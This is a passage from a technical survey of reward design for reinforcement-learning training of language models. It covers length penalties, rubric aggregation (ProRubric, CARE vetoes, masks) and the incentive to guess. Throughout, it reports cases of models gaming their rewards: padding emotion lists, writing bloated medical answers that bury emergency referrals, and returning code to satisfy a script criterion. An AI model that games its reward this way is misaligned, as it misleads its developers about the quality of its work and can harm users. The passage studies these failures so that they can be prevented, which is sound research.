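When Li, Lou and colleagues added a length score to the task reward, answers shrank quickly and the task reward worsened at every value of λ they tried. A run with Kimi k1.5's rule also collapsed, and they left its results out of their comparison. They attribute the collapse to adding the length score without a gate. But Moonshot AI trained Kimi k1.5 with a length reward, so the rule can work under some conditions.

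### Penalties for correct answers only

Several methods apply the length score only when R = 1. The simplest reduces the reward for a correct answer that exceeds a token limit, and ThinkPrune's veto removes it entirely. LC-R1 gives a correct answer a bonus of λ(1 − length ÷ longest length in the group). Its total reward is, apart from a constant factor, the correctness gate c(1 + λs), where *s* measures brevity.

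A third method, from Arora and Zanette, subtracts from a correct answer's reward

λ × σ((length − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation of length)

where σ is the same 0-to-1 function as in Wang and colleagues' logical AND.

All three need a clear line between success and failure, which a learned reward model doesn't provide. If it scores an answer 0.73, the developer has to decide whether that counts as correct.

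### Scaling the reward by length

Li, Lou and colleagues propose Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR3, which multiplies:

reward = R × 1 ÷ (1 + α × length ÷ group mean length)

α sets the strength of the penalty. At α = 0.33, the value used for mathematics and code, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its task reward. An answer half as long keeps 86%, and one twice as long keeps 60%. The rule compares each answer's length with the group's average, so if a hard problem draws longer answers than an easy one, its answers can be longer for the same penalty.

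The factor can't exceed 1, so cutting an average-length answer to almost nothing raises its reward by at most a third. The cut increases the overall reward only if the answer keeps more than three quarters of its task reward.

They choose α by a rule about advantages. A response with the group's highest task reward and average length shouldn't get a negative advantage, which means

(highest R in the group) ÷ (1 + α) ≥ mean rescaled reward of the group

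They try several values in a short run at the start of training and keep the largest that meets this condition in nearly all groups, for instance 99.9%.

The GR3 paper also shows that a stricter rule, that every top-scoring answer should keep a positive advantage, can't be guaranteed. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, the group's average is almost the average of the correct answers, and the longest of them must fall below it. Lowering α doesn't help, because it shrinks all the differences together. When all 16 are correct, even the weaker condition fails unless every answer has the same length, because the function 1/(1 + αz), where *z* is relative length, is convex, so its average over the group exceeds its value at the average length. GR3 therefore drops groups in which every answer earns the maximum. As an earlier section described, tiny differences in length become full-sized advantages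 in these groups.

### How length enters the advantage

Two propositions compare the rules. Let R̄ and S̄ be the group means. For a sum, a response's distance from the group's average reward is

(R − R̄) + λ(S − S̄)

and for a product it is

R(S − S̄) + S̄(R − R̄) − Cov(R, S)

GRPO then divides each by the standard deviation of the combined rewards. Both formulas are algebraic identities, so they hold for any scores. The length term S − S̄ has a fixed weight λ in the sum, while in the product its weight is R, the response's own task reward. A response with R = 0 is therefore the same distance from the average whatever its length.

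Suppose a group has two good answers with R = 0.9 and two poor ones with R = 0.1, and each pair has one answer of 500 tokens and one of 1,500, so the mean length is 1,000. With α = 1/3, S is 0.857 for the short answers and 0.667 for the long ones. The sum below uses λ = 1.

| Answer | R | S | Sum | Product | Advantage, sum | Advantage, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, short | 0.9 | 0.857 | 1.757 | 0.771 | +1.20 | +1.26 |
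| Good, long | 0.9 | 0.667 | 1.567 | 0.600 | +0.74 | +0.70 |
| Poor, short | 0.1 | 0.857 | 0.957 | 0.086 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Poor, long | 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.767 | 0.067 | −1.20 | −1.01 |

When the reward is a sum, being short raises the advantage of a good or a poor answer by 0.46. When it is a product, being short raises the good answer's advantage by 0.55 and the poor one's by 0.06.

Li, Lou and colleagues conclude that the product keeps length control weak while rewards are low and strengthens it as the model improves. That holds only for differences in reward within a group. If all four answers had R = 0.1, the products would differ by 0.019, but GRPO would divide by a correspondingly small standard deviation. The short answers would get +1 and the long ones −1, the same as if every R were 0.9. The length signal disappears only when the task reward is zero, which is common with a pass/fail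 check and rare with a learned score.

### Results after 800 steps

Li, Lou and colleagues compared GR3 with two kinds of correct-only penalty on mathematics, using a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows scores and average answer lengths after 800 training steps.

| Training reward | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
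| Veto above 4k tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Veto above 8k tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Arora and Zanette, λ = 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Arora and Zanette, λ = 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| GR3 | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

GR3 cut length by about a third on AIME and by more than half on MATH500, and scored slightly higher than training on correctness alone. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so GR3's three-point lead there amounts to about one problem. The vetoes hardly changed the score on MATH500, the easier benchmark, but lowered it by six to nine points on AIME, because a fixed limit most affects problems that need long solutions.

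A correctness gate doesn't make a length reward safe. Arora and Zanette's penalty never rewards a wrong answer, yet MATH500 accuracy fell to 76.0 and 60.5. Li, Lou and colleagues attribute the drop to dividing by the standard deviation of length. On easy problems the model's answers become nearly equal in length, so the standard deviation shrinks towards zero and a few extra tokens count as a large excess. The model then cuts its reasoning on easy problems and barely shortens it on hard ones. Asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, one model trained this way wrote a single line of working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

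GRPO's scaling probably made this worse, because λ cancels in groups where every answer is correct. That would help explain why even λ = 0.01 did so much damage. GR3 drops those groups, so part of its lead may come from dropping them and not from multiplying.

Longer runs gave similar results for GR3. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GR3 scored 60.1 on AIME 2024 using 7,923 tokens, while rewarding correctness alone scored 57.1 using 11,079. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, GR3 scored slightly lower, 41.6 against 42.4, with about a third fewer tokens. Li, Lou and colleagues suggest that shorter answers concentrate the reward on the reasoning steps that matter, but they don't test this directly. Their 16,384-token cap on training answers may also play a part, since a model whose answers average over 12,000 tokens must sometimes reach it.

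A strong multiplicative penalty also hurts performance. With the smaller model and α = 1, GR3 scored 34.9 on AIME 2024, below the 39.6 from rewarding correctness alone. On MATH500, its answers averaged 848 tokens and it scored 83.0, just under the untrained model's 83.9. At α = 0.33, it scored 45.2 on AIME 2024 and 89.3 on MATH500. Lowering α further lengthened the answers without consistently raising the scores.

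In chat, the multiplicative rule prevented a clear case of reward hacking. The test was a version of the AlpacaEval chat benchmark that corrects for its judge's bias toward long answers. Ordinary GRPO lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 40.1 to 33.9 while its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. GR3 raised the score to 44.1 with answers of 859 tokens.

### Smooth products and hard thresholds

When R is 0 or 1, a gated length penalty can be equivalent to multiplying R by a length factor S. The gated penalty gives a correct answer R + λP and a wrong one R, where P is a negative number that depends on length. If λP = S − 1, a correct answer earns 1 + (S − 1) = S and a wrong one earns 0, the same as under R × S.

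The two rules differ when the reward is graded. To keep the gate, a developer has to pick a threshold τ and apply the penalty only when R is above it. Suppose τ is 0.6 and S is 0.75. An answer with R = 0.7 then earns 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, while a worse answer of the same length with R = 0.59 gets no penalty and earns 0.59. Multiplying R by S gives them 0.525 and 0.44, so the better answer still scores higher.

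Li, Lou and colleagues tested this in their chat training. Every threshold they tried led to a lower task reward than ordinary GRPO and made answers shorter than the untrained model's usual length. The smooth product matched ordinary GRPO's reward and controlled length without shortening answers too much. They blame the jump at the threshold, but the chat runs used an α of only 0.00133, at which an average-length answer loses about a tenth of a percent of its reward. A jump that small could matter only when the answers in a group have nearly equal scores, because GRPO then magnifies the difference. The result is evidence against thresholds on a learned score, but it isn't evidence about gates whose condition a program can check.

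Multiplying a negative learned score by the length factor would favour the longer answer. Li, Lou and colleagues avoid this by scoring each answer against a reference through σ, as Wang and colleagues did.

### Factors that stay above zero

A single product can mix hard and soft factors. *SCOPE-RL*, whose bounded penalties an earlier section introduced, gives a wrong answer zero. For a correct one, a judge model sorts the reasoning steps into useful, mechanical, redundant, needlessly backtracking and mistaken, and the reward is

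(share of useful steps) × (product of the penalty factors) × 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 × ln(N + 1))

where N is the number of steps. The penalty weights run from 0.05 for mechanical steps to 0.40 for mistaken ones, so even a solution made up entirely of mistaken steps would keep 60% at this stage. The length factor is mild as well. It falls from 0.45 at 10 steps to 0.40 at 20. Neither factor can reach zero, though the share of useful steps can.

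For example, a correct 20-step solution with 12 useful steps, 4 mechanical, 3 redundant and 1 mistaken has a useful share of 0.6. Its penalties multiply to 0.94 and its length factor is 0.40, so its reward is about 0.22. A correct 10-step solution with 8 useful and 2 mechanical steps earns about 0.36. Dropping useful steps to shorten a solution raises the reward only if the length factor gains more than the useful share loses.

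The tests support keeping every factor. Liu, Xu and their co-workers at Baidu started with an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 65.9% accuracy on four benchmarks after an earlier training stage. Training with the full reward left accuracy about the same, at 66.4%, and cut the average answer from 6,948 tokens to 5,815. Without the length factor, answers grew to 7,882 tokens and accuracy fell to 63.3%. Without the useful-step factor, answers shrank to 4,281 tokens and accuracy fell to 58.8%, the largest drop from removing one factor. A simpler penalty for overlong answers resulted in 59.8% accuracy and an average of 6,424 tokens.

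### When the answer is a list

A model can also hack a reward by writing longer answers when the reward has no length term. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list, in its own words, the emotions a person shows in a video clip. The reward compared the list with human labels after merging synonyms, so "happy, joyful, cheerful" scored the same as "happy", and each further word was another chance to match a label. The model learned to pad its answers with emotion words.

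They multiplied the accuracy reward by a length factor equal to 1 for any list no longer than the human one. Beyond that length it falls. If the human list has *m* words and the model's has *n*, the three versions they tried are

1 ÷ (*n* − *m* + 1), *m* ÷ *n*, and log *m* ÷ log *n*

For three human labels and six predicted words, these give 0.25, 0.5 and 0.61. The last version is meant to be the most lenient, but when there is only one human label, log *m* is zero, so one extra word reduces the reward to zero.

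All three versions stopped the padding. The benchmark score was 68.39 without a factor and between 67.60 and 68.05 with one. The strictest version also lowered the reward during training. The small drop in score may not mean worse recognition, because the benchmark merges synonyms the same way the reward does and so also favours padded answers. Unlike GR3's factor, these factors don't reward a list for being shorter than the human one, so the model gains nothing by dropping a correct word.

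## Vetoes and all-or-nothing groups in rubric rewards

Padding also pays when a judge model marks an open-ended answer against a rubric, because each extra piece of advice may satisfy another criterion. Developers typically use a separate rubric for each prompt, often with 20 to 30 criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues compared two ways of turning such a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately, and the reward is a weighted sum:

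reward = (total weight of the criteria the response meets) ÷ (total weight of the desirable criteria)

Criteria that describe something to avoid have negative weights, and the result is clipped to the range from 0 to 1. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives the response one overall score, so it decides how much a missed criterion should lower the score.

Most rubric training adds up the scores for individual criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines how this affects medical advice and proposes an alternative, ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it.

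### Higher scores and worse medical advice

ProRubric's developers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with GRPO for 300 steps, repeating each run with three random seeds. A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then graded the models for coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Coverage is the score on question-specific criteria, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising clinicians wrote and the developers kept out of training. These criteria test whether the response makes the right decision for the user, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

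Before training, the 4B model scored 26.6 for coverage and 54.1 for appropriateness. Training on the weighted sum raised coverage to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness to 26.0, and the average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires a referral that isn't lost in verbose text. In a repeat run that saved the model every 50 steps, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50.

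Judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose them in 66% of the pairs on which it had a consistent preference, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for a clinician on these criteria, since its agreement with physicians' labels was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

Mahmoud and colleagues had already reported this kind of reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and blamed rubrics that leave out important faults. ProRubric's developers instead blame adding the criterion scores together. Their main evidence comes from keeping the criteria fixed and changing only how the reward combines them.

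### Groups that pay only when complete

ProRubric prepares each rubric once, before training. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. For medical triage, these are ruling out emergencies, planning the examination and tests, and deciding where the patient should go. The model then rewrites each group as a short paragraph. A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs, and the reward is

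reward = Σ (group weight × product of the pass/fail scores in the group) ÷ (total weight of all groups)

A criterion that describes something to avoid counts as met when the response avoids it. Criteria are multiplied within each group, so a group adds to the reward only if all its criteria are met, and the group scores are summed. As an earlier section showed for products in general, meeting one criterion raises the expected reward only in proportion to the probability that the rest of its group is met.

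Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, a sentence naming a fault that fails the whole group whatever else the response contains, such as delaying urgent care. The clause can cover faults that the original criteria never mention, such as an unnecessary high-risk test. In practice, the judge reads the paragraph, including the failure clause, and returns one verdict for the group without multiplying anything.

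One training prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its original rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233, and ProRubric turns them into four groups:

| Group | Weight | Example of what fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | Presenting the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | Giving only harmless explanations |
| Expected examination and tests | 36 | Leaving out CT scans of both regions |
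| Clear communication | 20 | Using unexplained jargon |

Under the weighted sum, missing a criterion with a weight of 10 lowers the reward by about 4%. Under ProRubric, missing it lowers the reward by 25% if it belongs to the emergency group. An answer that fails to recognise the emergency but does everything else well still gets 75% of the reward. The group on possible causes has twice the weight of the emergency group because its criteria had more weight in the original list, and ProRubric has no rule that puts emergencies first.

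### Testing a reward before training on it

Without training a model, ProRubric also measured what each reward encourages. It edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to imitate trained models' habits, and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100. The middle column shows a version that groups the original criteria word for word, without failure clauses.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Verbatim groups | ProRubric |
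|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A paraphrase raised every reward by about one point, so changes of that size are probably noise. Under the weighted sum, an answer that drops its most important recommendation and names one more item scores about six points higher than the original. Grouping the criteria removed the reward for naming items, but only ProRubric, which includes failure clauses, heavily penalized the needless test.

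Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward only slightly under each of the three rules. All-or-nothing scoring may explain part of this. If an answer already fails a group, removing more of the content the group requires can't lower the reward further, and the untrained model's answers met few of the criteria. A strict AND therefore lowers the reward for a missing recommendation only in answers that are otherwise nearly complete.

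### Changing the rule with the criteria fixed

The table gives the medical results for the 4B model, with each trained row averaged over three seeds.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
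| Verbatim groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Verbatim grouping is the cleanest test of the AND because the judge gets the same criteria as under the sum. It recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 appropriateness points that the sum had lost, or about a third. ProRubric recovered 10.8 points, and both rules had higher coverage than the sum.

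Halving the length limit cut the average answer by 42% but raised appropriateness by only about a point, although those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Changing the weights didn't help either. The developers tripled the weight of the critical criteria, which made up 13.5% of the list, set the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and gave a negative weight to criteria that asked for needless tests. Appropriateness stayed at 25.3, which fits the earlier finding that weights are a poor substitute for a gate.

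A KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point, mattered more. With the summed reward, a small penalty left appropriateness between 26 and 28 and lowered coverage. A larger penalty raised appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4, so the model had learned little.

ProRubric combined better with the penalty than the sum did. At a middle strength, it reached 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the sum with the same penalty reached 27.9 and 27.7. The model kept nearly half of ProRubric's gain in coverage and lost only about six points of appropriateness. At the largest penalty, though, ProRubric's lead was 4.3 points, short of the 5-point minimum the developers had set in advance.

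The gains extended beyond health questions. Averaged over seven benchmarks covering writing, dialogue, medicine and science, ProRubric scored 46.9 with the 4B model and the sum scored 45.6, a difference of 1.3 points (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4). With the 8B model, the averages were 52.2 and 50.4.

### How much of the gain comes from the hard AND

The results don't show that all-or-nothing scoring works better than softer rules. A version of ProRubric that gave each group one of four levels of credit did about as well as the binary version. So did a single holistic score over the original checklist, which needs no grouping. At 8B, the holistic score was slightly ahead on appropriateness, 47.6 to 45.8. The ProRubric paper doesn't claim that a hard AND is the better operator. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns credit by itself.

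ProRubric also tested a stricter AND by putting all the criteria into a single group. About two thirds of the GRPO groups then contained only identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. Appropriateness was unchanged, but coverage was 1.5 points lower.

Appropriateness also fell under every rubric reward. The 8B model's score dropped from 62.5 to 29.5 with the sum and to 45.8 with ProRubric. Because the group scores are still added together, extra material can earn credit in one group that makes up for a failure in another. In a separate check on 35 medical cases, the developers appended relevant material that no criterion required, which raised ProRubric's reward by 48.8 points and the sum's by 41.4. After training on ProRubric, the 4B model wrote answers more than three times as long as the untrained model's. The blind judges disagreed about whether training had helped. DeepSeek-V4-Pro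 chose ProRubric's medical answers over the untrained model's in about two thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%.

Changing the list of criteria also had a large effect. The developers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. They gave it a weight similar to that of a whole ProRubric group. With this addition, the weighted sum reached 34.2 for appropriateness, about the same as verbatim grouping without it. ProRubric rose to 43.1 and the holistic score to 44.1. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics omit something important, but the added criterion is almost the same as the clinicians' criteria, so the comparison partly tests the effect of training on the target.

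Ordinary supervised training did better still in medicine. Fine-tuning the 4B model on good example responses raised its appropriateness score to 66.3, with coverage about level with ProRubric's. But it lowered the model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points, while ProRubric lowered it by 0.1. A developer with good example answers and a narrow purpose might therefore not need a rubric reward.

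Another possible weakness is that DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and graded the final answers. Groups written by a different model gave almost the same appropriateness, 38.1 compared with 39.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's groups on the same seed. The verbatim groups and the holistic score don't depend on rewritten text, so they avoid part of the problem.

### Science and writing behave differently

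The developers repeated the comparison in four domains, replacing the clinicians' criteria with four general ones. The new criteria were that a response answers the main request first, suits the user's context, leaves out useless or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows how much appropriateness changed relative to the untrained 4B model.

| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
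|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, grouping the original criteria or scoring them holistically recovered most of the loss. In science, these changes recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with ProRubric's 7.5, so ProRubric's rewriting of the criteria into groups seems to have mattered there. Science criteria require work such as deriving a threshold energy, so naming a term doesn't satisfy them. In 195 of 300 science answers, naming an extra item left the weighted-sum reward unchanged. But the weighted sum still rewarded further correct material, which made the answers longer and less focused.

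Whether this was bad depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the sum-trained model's science answers to the untrained model's in almost every decided pair, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 90%. On ResearchQA, a benchmark where breadth is part of the goal, ProRubric scored slightly below the sum (61.1 versus 62.9 at 4B) because its answers sometimes left out niche cases.

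On writing tasks, the weighted sum improved appropriateness, so adding criteria doesn't always do harm. The developers don't know why, but suggest that writing models may work new material into the text instead of just appending it. The rubrics also differ greatly between domains. Science questions have about 7.5 criteria each, some with negative weights, while questions in the other domains have 27 to 32 positive ones. Four domains are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric.

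### Masks for essential criteria

An all-or-nothing group gives no extra weight to its most important criterion. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, one of which is the key decision, and ProRubric-style grouping divides them into two groups of five. Response X meets every criterion except the key one. Response Y meets only the key one and three others from the same group. X earns credit for one group and Y earns none, even though only Y meets the key criterion.

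| Rule | X: misses only the key criterion | Y: meets the key criterion and three others |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Two all-or-nothing groups | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum with a veto on the key criterion | 0 | 0.4 |

The groups lower X's reward but still rank it above Y, because Y loses its whole group's reward over one minor omission. Only a rule that treats the key criterion differently from the others ranks Y first. The correctness gate does this when a program can check the main goal, and several rubric methods do it by labelling criteria.

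In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei use such labels to train Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images. Frontier models write a rubric for each question and mark every criterion as essential or additional. Where a criterion has a checkable value, such as a time or the position of an object, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the target. A judge grades the other criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the criterion scores multiplied by a gate, which they call a mask. The mask is 0 in two cases:

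- at least one essential criterion scores below 0.5
- two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1

With three essential criteria, scores of 1, 1 and 0.5 pass. Scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 lose the whole reward, as do 1, 1 and 0. Additional criteria can therefore raise the reward only once the response has largely met the essential ones. A second mask removes the whole reward when the response falls into a repetition loop or mixes languages, so the full rule is

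reward = content mask × format mask × weighted sum

Before applying the mask, Yu and colleagues stretch each criterion's scores within a GRPO group so that small differences count for more. Whether a response passes therefore depends on the other responses in its group. Suppose a rescaled score must be at least 0.5 to pass, and a response scores 0.6 on how well its box matches the right region of an image. If the group's scores run from 0.2 to 1, the rescaled score is 0.5 and the response passes. If they run from 0.4 to 1, the rescaled score is 0.33 and the response loses its whole reward.

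The rescaling can also let a response pass the mask despite failing an essential criterion. When a group's scores run only from 0.1 to 0.4, the rescaling rule caps them at 0.5 to keep a failed response from earning full credit. The best response then gets 0.5, which the mask counts as partly satisfied, and the mask allows one essential criterion at that level.

Yu and colleagues compared the method with training on the final answer alone, using three training sets. Average accuracy over 15 benchmarks was 73.5 before training. It rose to 76.4–77.4 with answer-only training and to 77.7–78.2 with rubrics. They didn't train a version without the mask, so the gain over answer-only training could come from the extra criteria, the programmed checks, the rescaling or the mask. Their only separate test of components concerns the judge's accuracy.

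### Vetoes on listed faults

A mask for essential criteria applies when a response lacks something it needs, while a veto applies when it contains something it shouldn't. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), Tian, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 50,248 image questions. Gemini-3-Pro wrote about seven criteria per question and labelled each one essential, important, optional or pitfall. A pitfall criterion describes a likely hallucination or reasoning trap that the response must avoid.

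For responses without a pitfall, the reward mixes two scores:

reward = α × (final answer is correct) + (1 − α) × (weighted share of positive criteria met)

A confirmed pitfall cancels both parts of the reward. If α were 0.5, a response with the right answer that met 80% of the rubric by weight would earn 0.9, but it would earn 0 if it also invented an object that the rubric lists as a pitfall. This is stricter than a correctness gate because a response with the right answer can still earn nothing, which can keep a model from getting credit for a right answer that it reached through a false visual claim.

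The veto also makes errors in the rubric more harmful. The judge sees the response and the criterion but not the image, so if Gemini-3-Pro has described the image wrongly, a response that describes it correctly could trigger the veto and lose the reward for a right answer.

Tian and colleagues didn't measure what the veto adds. On a group of general and academic benchmarks, training on the answer alone averaged 66.25, adding the rubric to the reward raised this to 67.74, and scoring the criteria separately along the response raised it to 68.04. None of these comparisons removes the pitfall veto while keeping the rest of the rubric, so the 1.49-point gain from adding the rubric combines the effects of partial credit and the veto.

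### CARE's test of a veto

A list of faults written before training can't include the ones a model discovers later. In *CARE* (2026), Li, Song and colleagues add faults to the rubric as they appear. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a reference answer for every prompt. During training, the method works in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of responses, and the judge scores each by the share of criteria it meets.
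2. The judge compares the highest-scoring response with the reference answer and decides whether it met any criterion by exploiting a loophole.
3. If it did, the judge rewrites the weak criterion or adds a "resist" criterion that forbids the trick.
4. If it didn't, the judge looks for a real difference in quality between the two responses and turns this into a sharper criterion.

From then on, the reward for that prompt is

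reward = (share of all criteria met) × (product of the scores on the resist criteria)

Every resist criterion scores 0 or 1, so breaking one removes the whole reward. In one example, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, and the rubric required only that the response be a script. The model returned Python code, which satisfied the criterion. The judge then added a resist criterion requiring the script to be a sports broadcast or announcement. If a response met nine of ten criteria and failed a resist criterion, a plain average would still give a reward of 0.9, while the veto would give 0.

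Li, Song and colleagues ran the same procedure with the resist criteria included in the average and with them used as a veto. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Arena-Hard measures the quality of answers to difficult chat prompts, and the second column gives scores adjusted for style. InfoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows instructions. The middle three rows are for runs that used only the part of the method that repairs loopholes.

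| Training | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-adjusted | InfoBench | FollowBench level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, plain average | 2.0 | 1.9 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| Resist criteria in the average | 3.4 | 5.1 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| Resist criteria as a veto | 5.3 | 9.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| Veto, but no reference answer | 4.4 | 5.7 | 77.4 | 2.57 |
| Full method | 10.7 | 11.8 | 83.9 | 3.15 |

The veto did better than the average on every measure, though by only about two points on InfoBench. This is the most direct evidence for a veto in rubric training, because the two runs differ in how they enforce the same kind of criterion. However, the judge writes new criteria in response to what each model does, so the two rubrics probably drifted apart during training.

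Each new criterion also had limited time to affect training. One pass through the 9,000 prompts took about 94 steps, and a new criterion took effect only when its prompt came up again. Over 300 steps, a new veto could therefore affect only about two later visits to its prompt.

The veto helped only when the judge reliably detected loopholes. In an audit, people agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions when it had a reference answer and with 67.1% when it didn't. Without the reference, the version with a veto scored 77.4 on InfoBench, lower than a fixed rubric without resist criteria. A good response loses all of its reward to a mistaken veto, rather than the fraction it would lose to a mistaken criterion in an average.

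Sharpening the criteria was in some respects at least as useful as repairing loopholes. Used alone, with no veto, it scored 9.3 on Arena-Hard and 2.98 on FollowBench, but 81.1 on InfoBench. Its win rate against the reference answers rose quickly, then fell after about step 200. With the veto and the repairs added, the win rate kept rising through the full 300 steps and reached 47%. Li, Song and colleagues attribute this stability to the combination.

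Earlier methods also used vetoes. Li, Song and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) and He and colleagues' *AdvancedIF* (2026) as rubric work in which similar rewards proved effective. They give no figure for the veto's contribution in either, so their own comparison is the clearer evidence.

### Prerequisites between criteria

A veto on one criterion can withhold credit for parts of a response that don't depend on it. Lv, Chen and colleagues take a more selective approach in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026). Adding up the scores may give a response credit for a later criterion even when it fails an earlier one that the later one depends on, which they call false credit propagation. To address this, they mark these dependencies in a graph and use it when combining the scores.

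Suppose a patient describes a rash that points to meningitis, and the rubric rewards a response for recognising possible meningitis, explaining why treatment is urgent, and advising the patient about fluids. If the scores are added, a response that calls the rash an allergy but mentions that meningitis needs urgent treatment could still earn credit for explaining the urgency. If the graph makes recognition a prerequisite for the explanation, the response earns nothing for either. It can still earn credit for the advice about fluids, which doesn't depend on the diagnosis.

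If the three criteria formed an all-or-nothing group, a response with the right diagnosis and explanation but no advice about fluids would earn nothing. The graph would give it credit for the two criteria it met, because a graph withholds credit only for a failed criterion and those that depend on it. But a person or a model has to identify the dependencies, which ProRubric's grouping doesn't require. A graph also doesn't give the most important criterion priority unless other criteria depend on it. In this example, a response could miss the diagnosis and still earn the credit for fluids, so a rubric with many independent minor criteria would still have much of the original problem.

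### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (2026), by Yang, Guo and colleagues, tries to reduce reward hacking without a gate by removing criteria at random during training, so that no single criterion earns a response credit every time.

But random removal doesn't by itself stop success on one criterion from making up for failure on another. Suppose the reward for responses X and Y from the earlier example is the average over five of the ten equal criteria, chosen at random. Averaged over many draws, X still earns 0.9 and Y 0.4, as with the full list. In any single draw, Y can at most tie X, because X misses only the key criterion and so always meets at least four of the five, while Y meets only four criteria in total.

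Removing criteria could still change training through GRPO's standardisation, or by making some loopholes earn reward less regularly. It also needs no labels, groups or extra judgement about which criteria matter, so it is easy to try alongside a gate. ProRubric discusses both dropout and the prerequisite graph as related work but doesn't train with either, so its results don't show whether an all-or-nothing group does better than these alternatives.

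## Gates against guessing: evidence, reasoning and tool calls

Vetoes and masks withhold reward from responses with known faults, but a lucky guess has no fault in its final answer, so a correctness gate gives it the same base reward as a solved problem. Developers have tried to fix this by also scoring other parts of the response, such as the evidence it cites, its reasoning steps or its tool calls. These checks can reduce the reward for lucky guesses. But guessing still brings more reward on average than admitting ignorance, unless wrong answers score lower than such admissions.

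### Why a zero doesn't deter guessing

Suppose a model doesn't know an answer and can either guess or reply "I don't know". A product, a strict AND and a correctness gate all give zero to a wrong answer, and also to "I don't know", because it isn't a correct answer. Guessing therefore never scores lower than saying "I don't know", even if it succeeds only 1% of the time.

Requiring evidence as well doesn't change this. A guess on a four-option question is right 25% of the time. If the model finds a passage that satisfies the grader for one in five of its correct guesses, guessing still earns a positive average reward of 0.05.

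To deter guessing, a wrong answer has to score below "I don't know". Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one −*k* and "I don't know" *a*. A model with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average by answering, so answering pays only if

*p* > (*a* + *k*) ÷ (1 + *k*)

| Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Right answer | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 30% |
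| −1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
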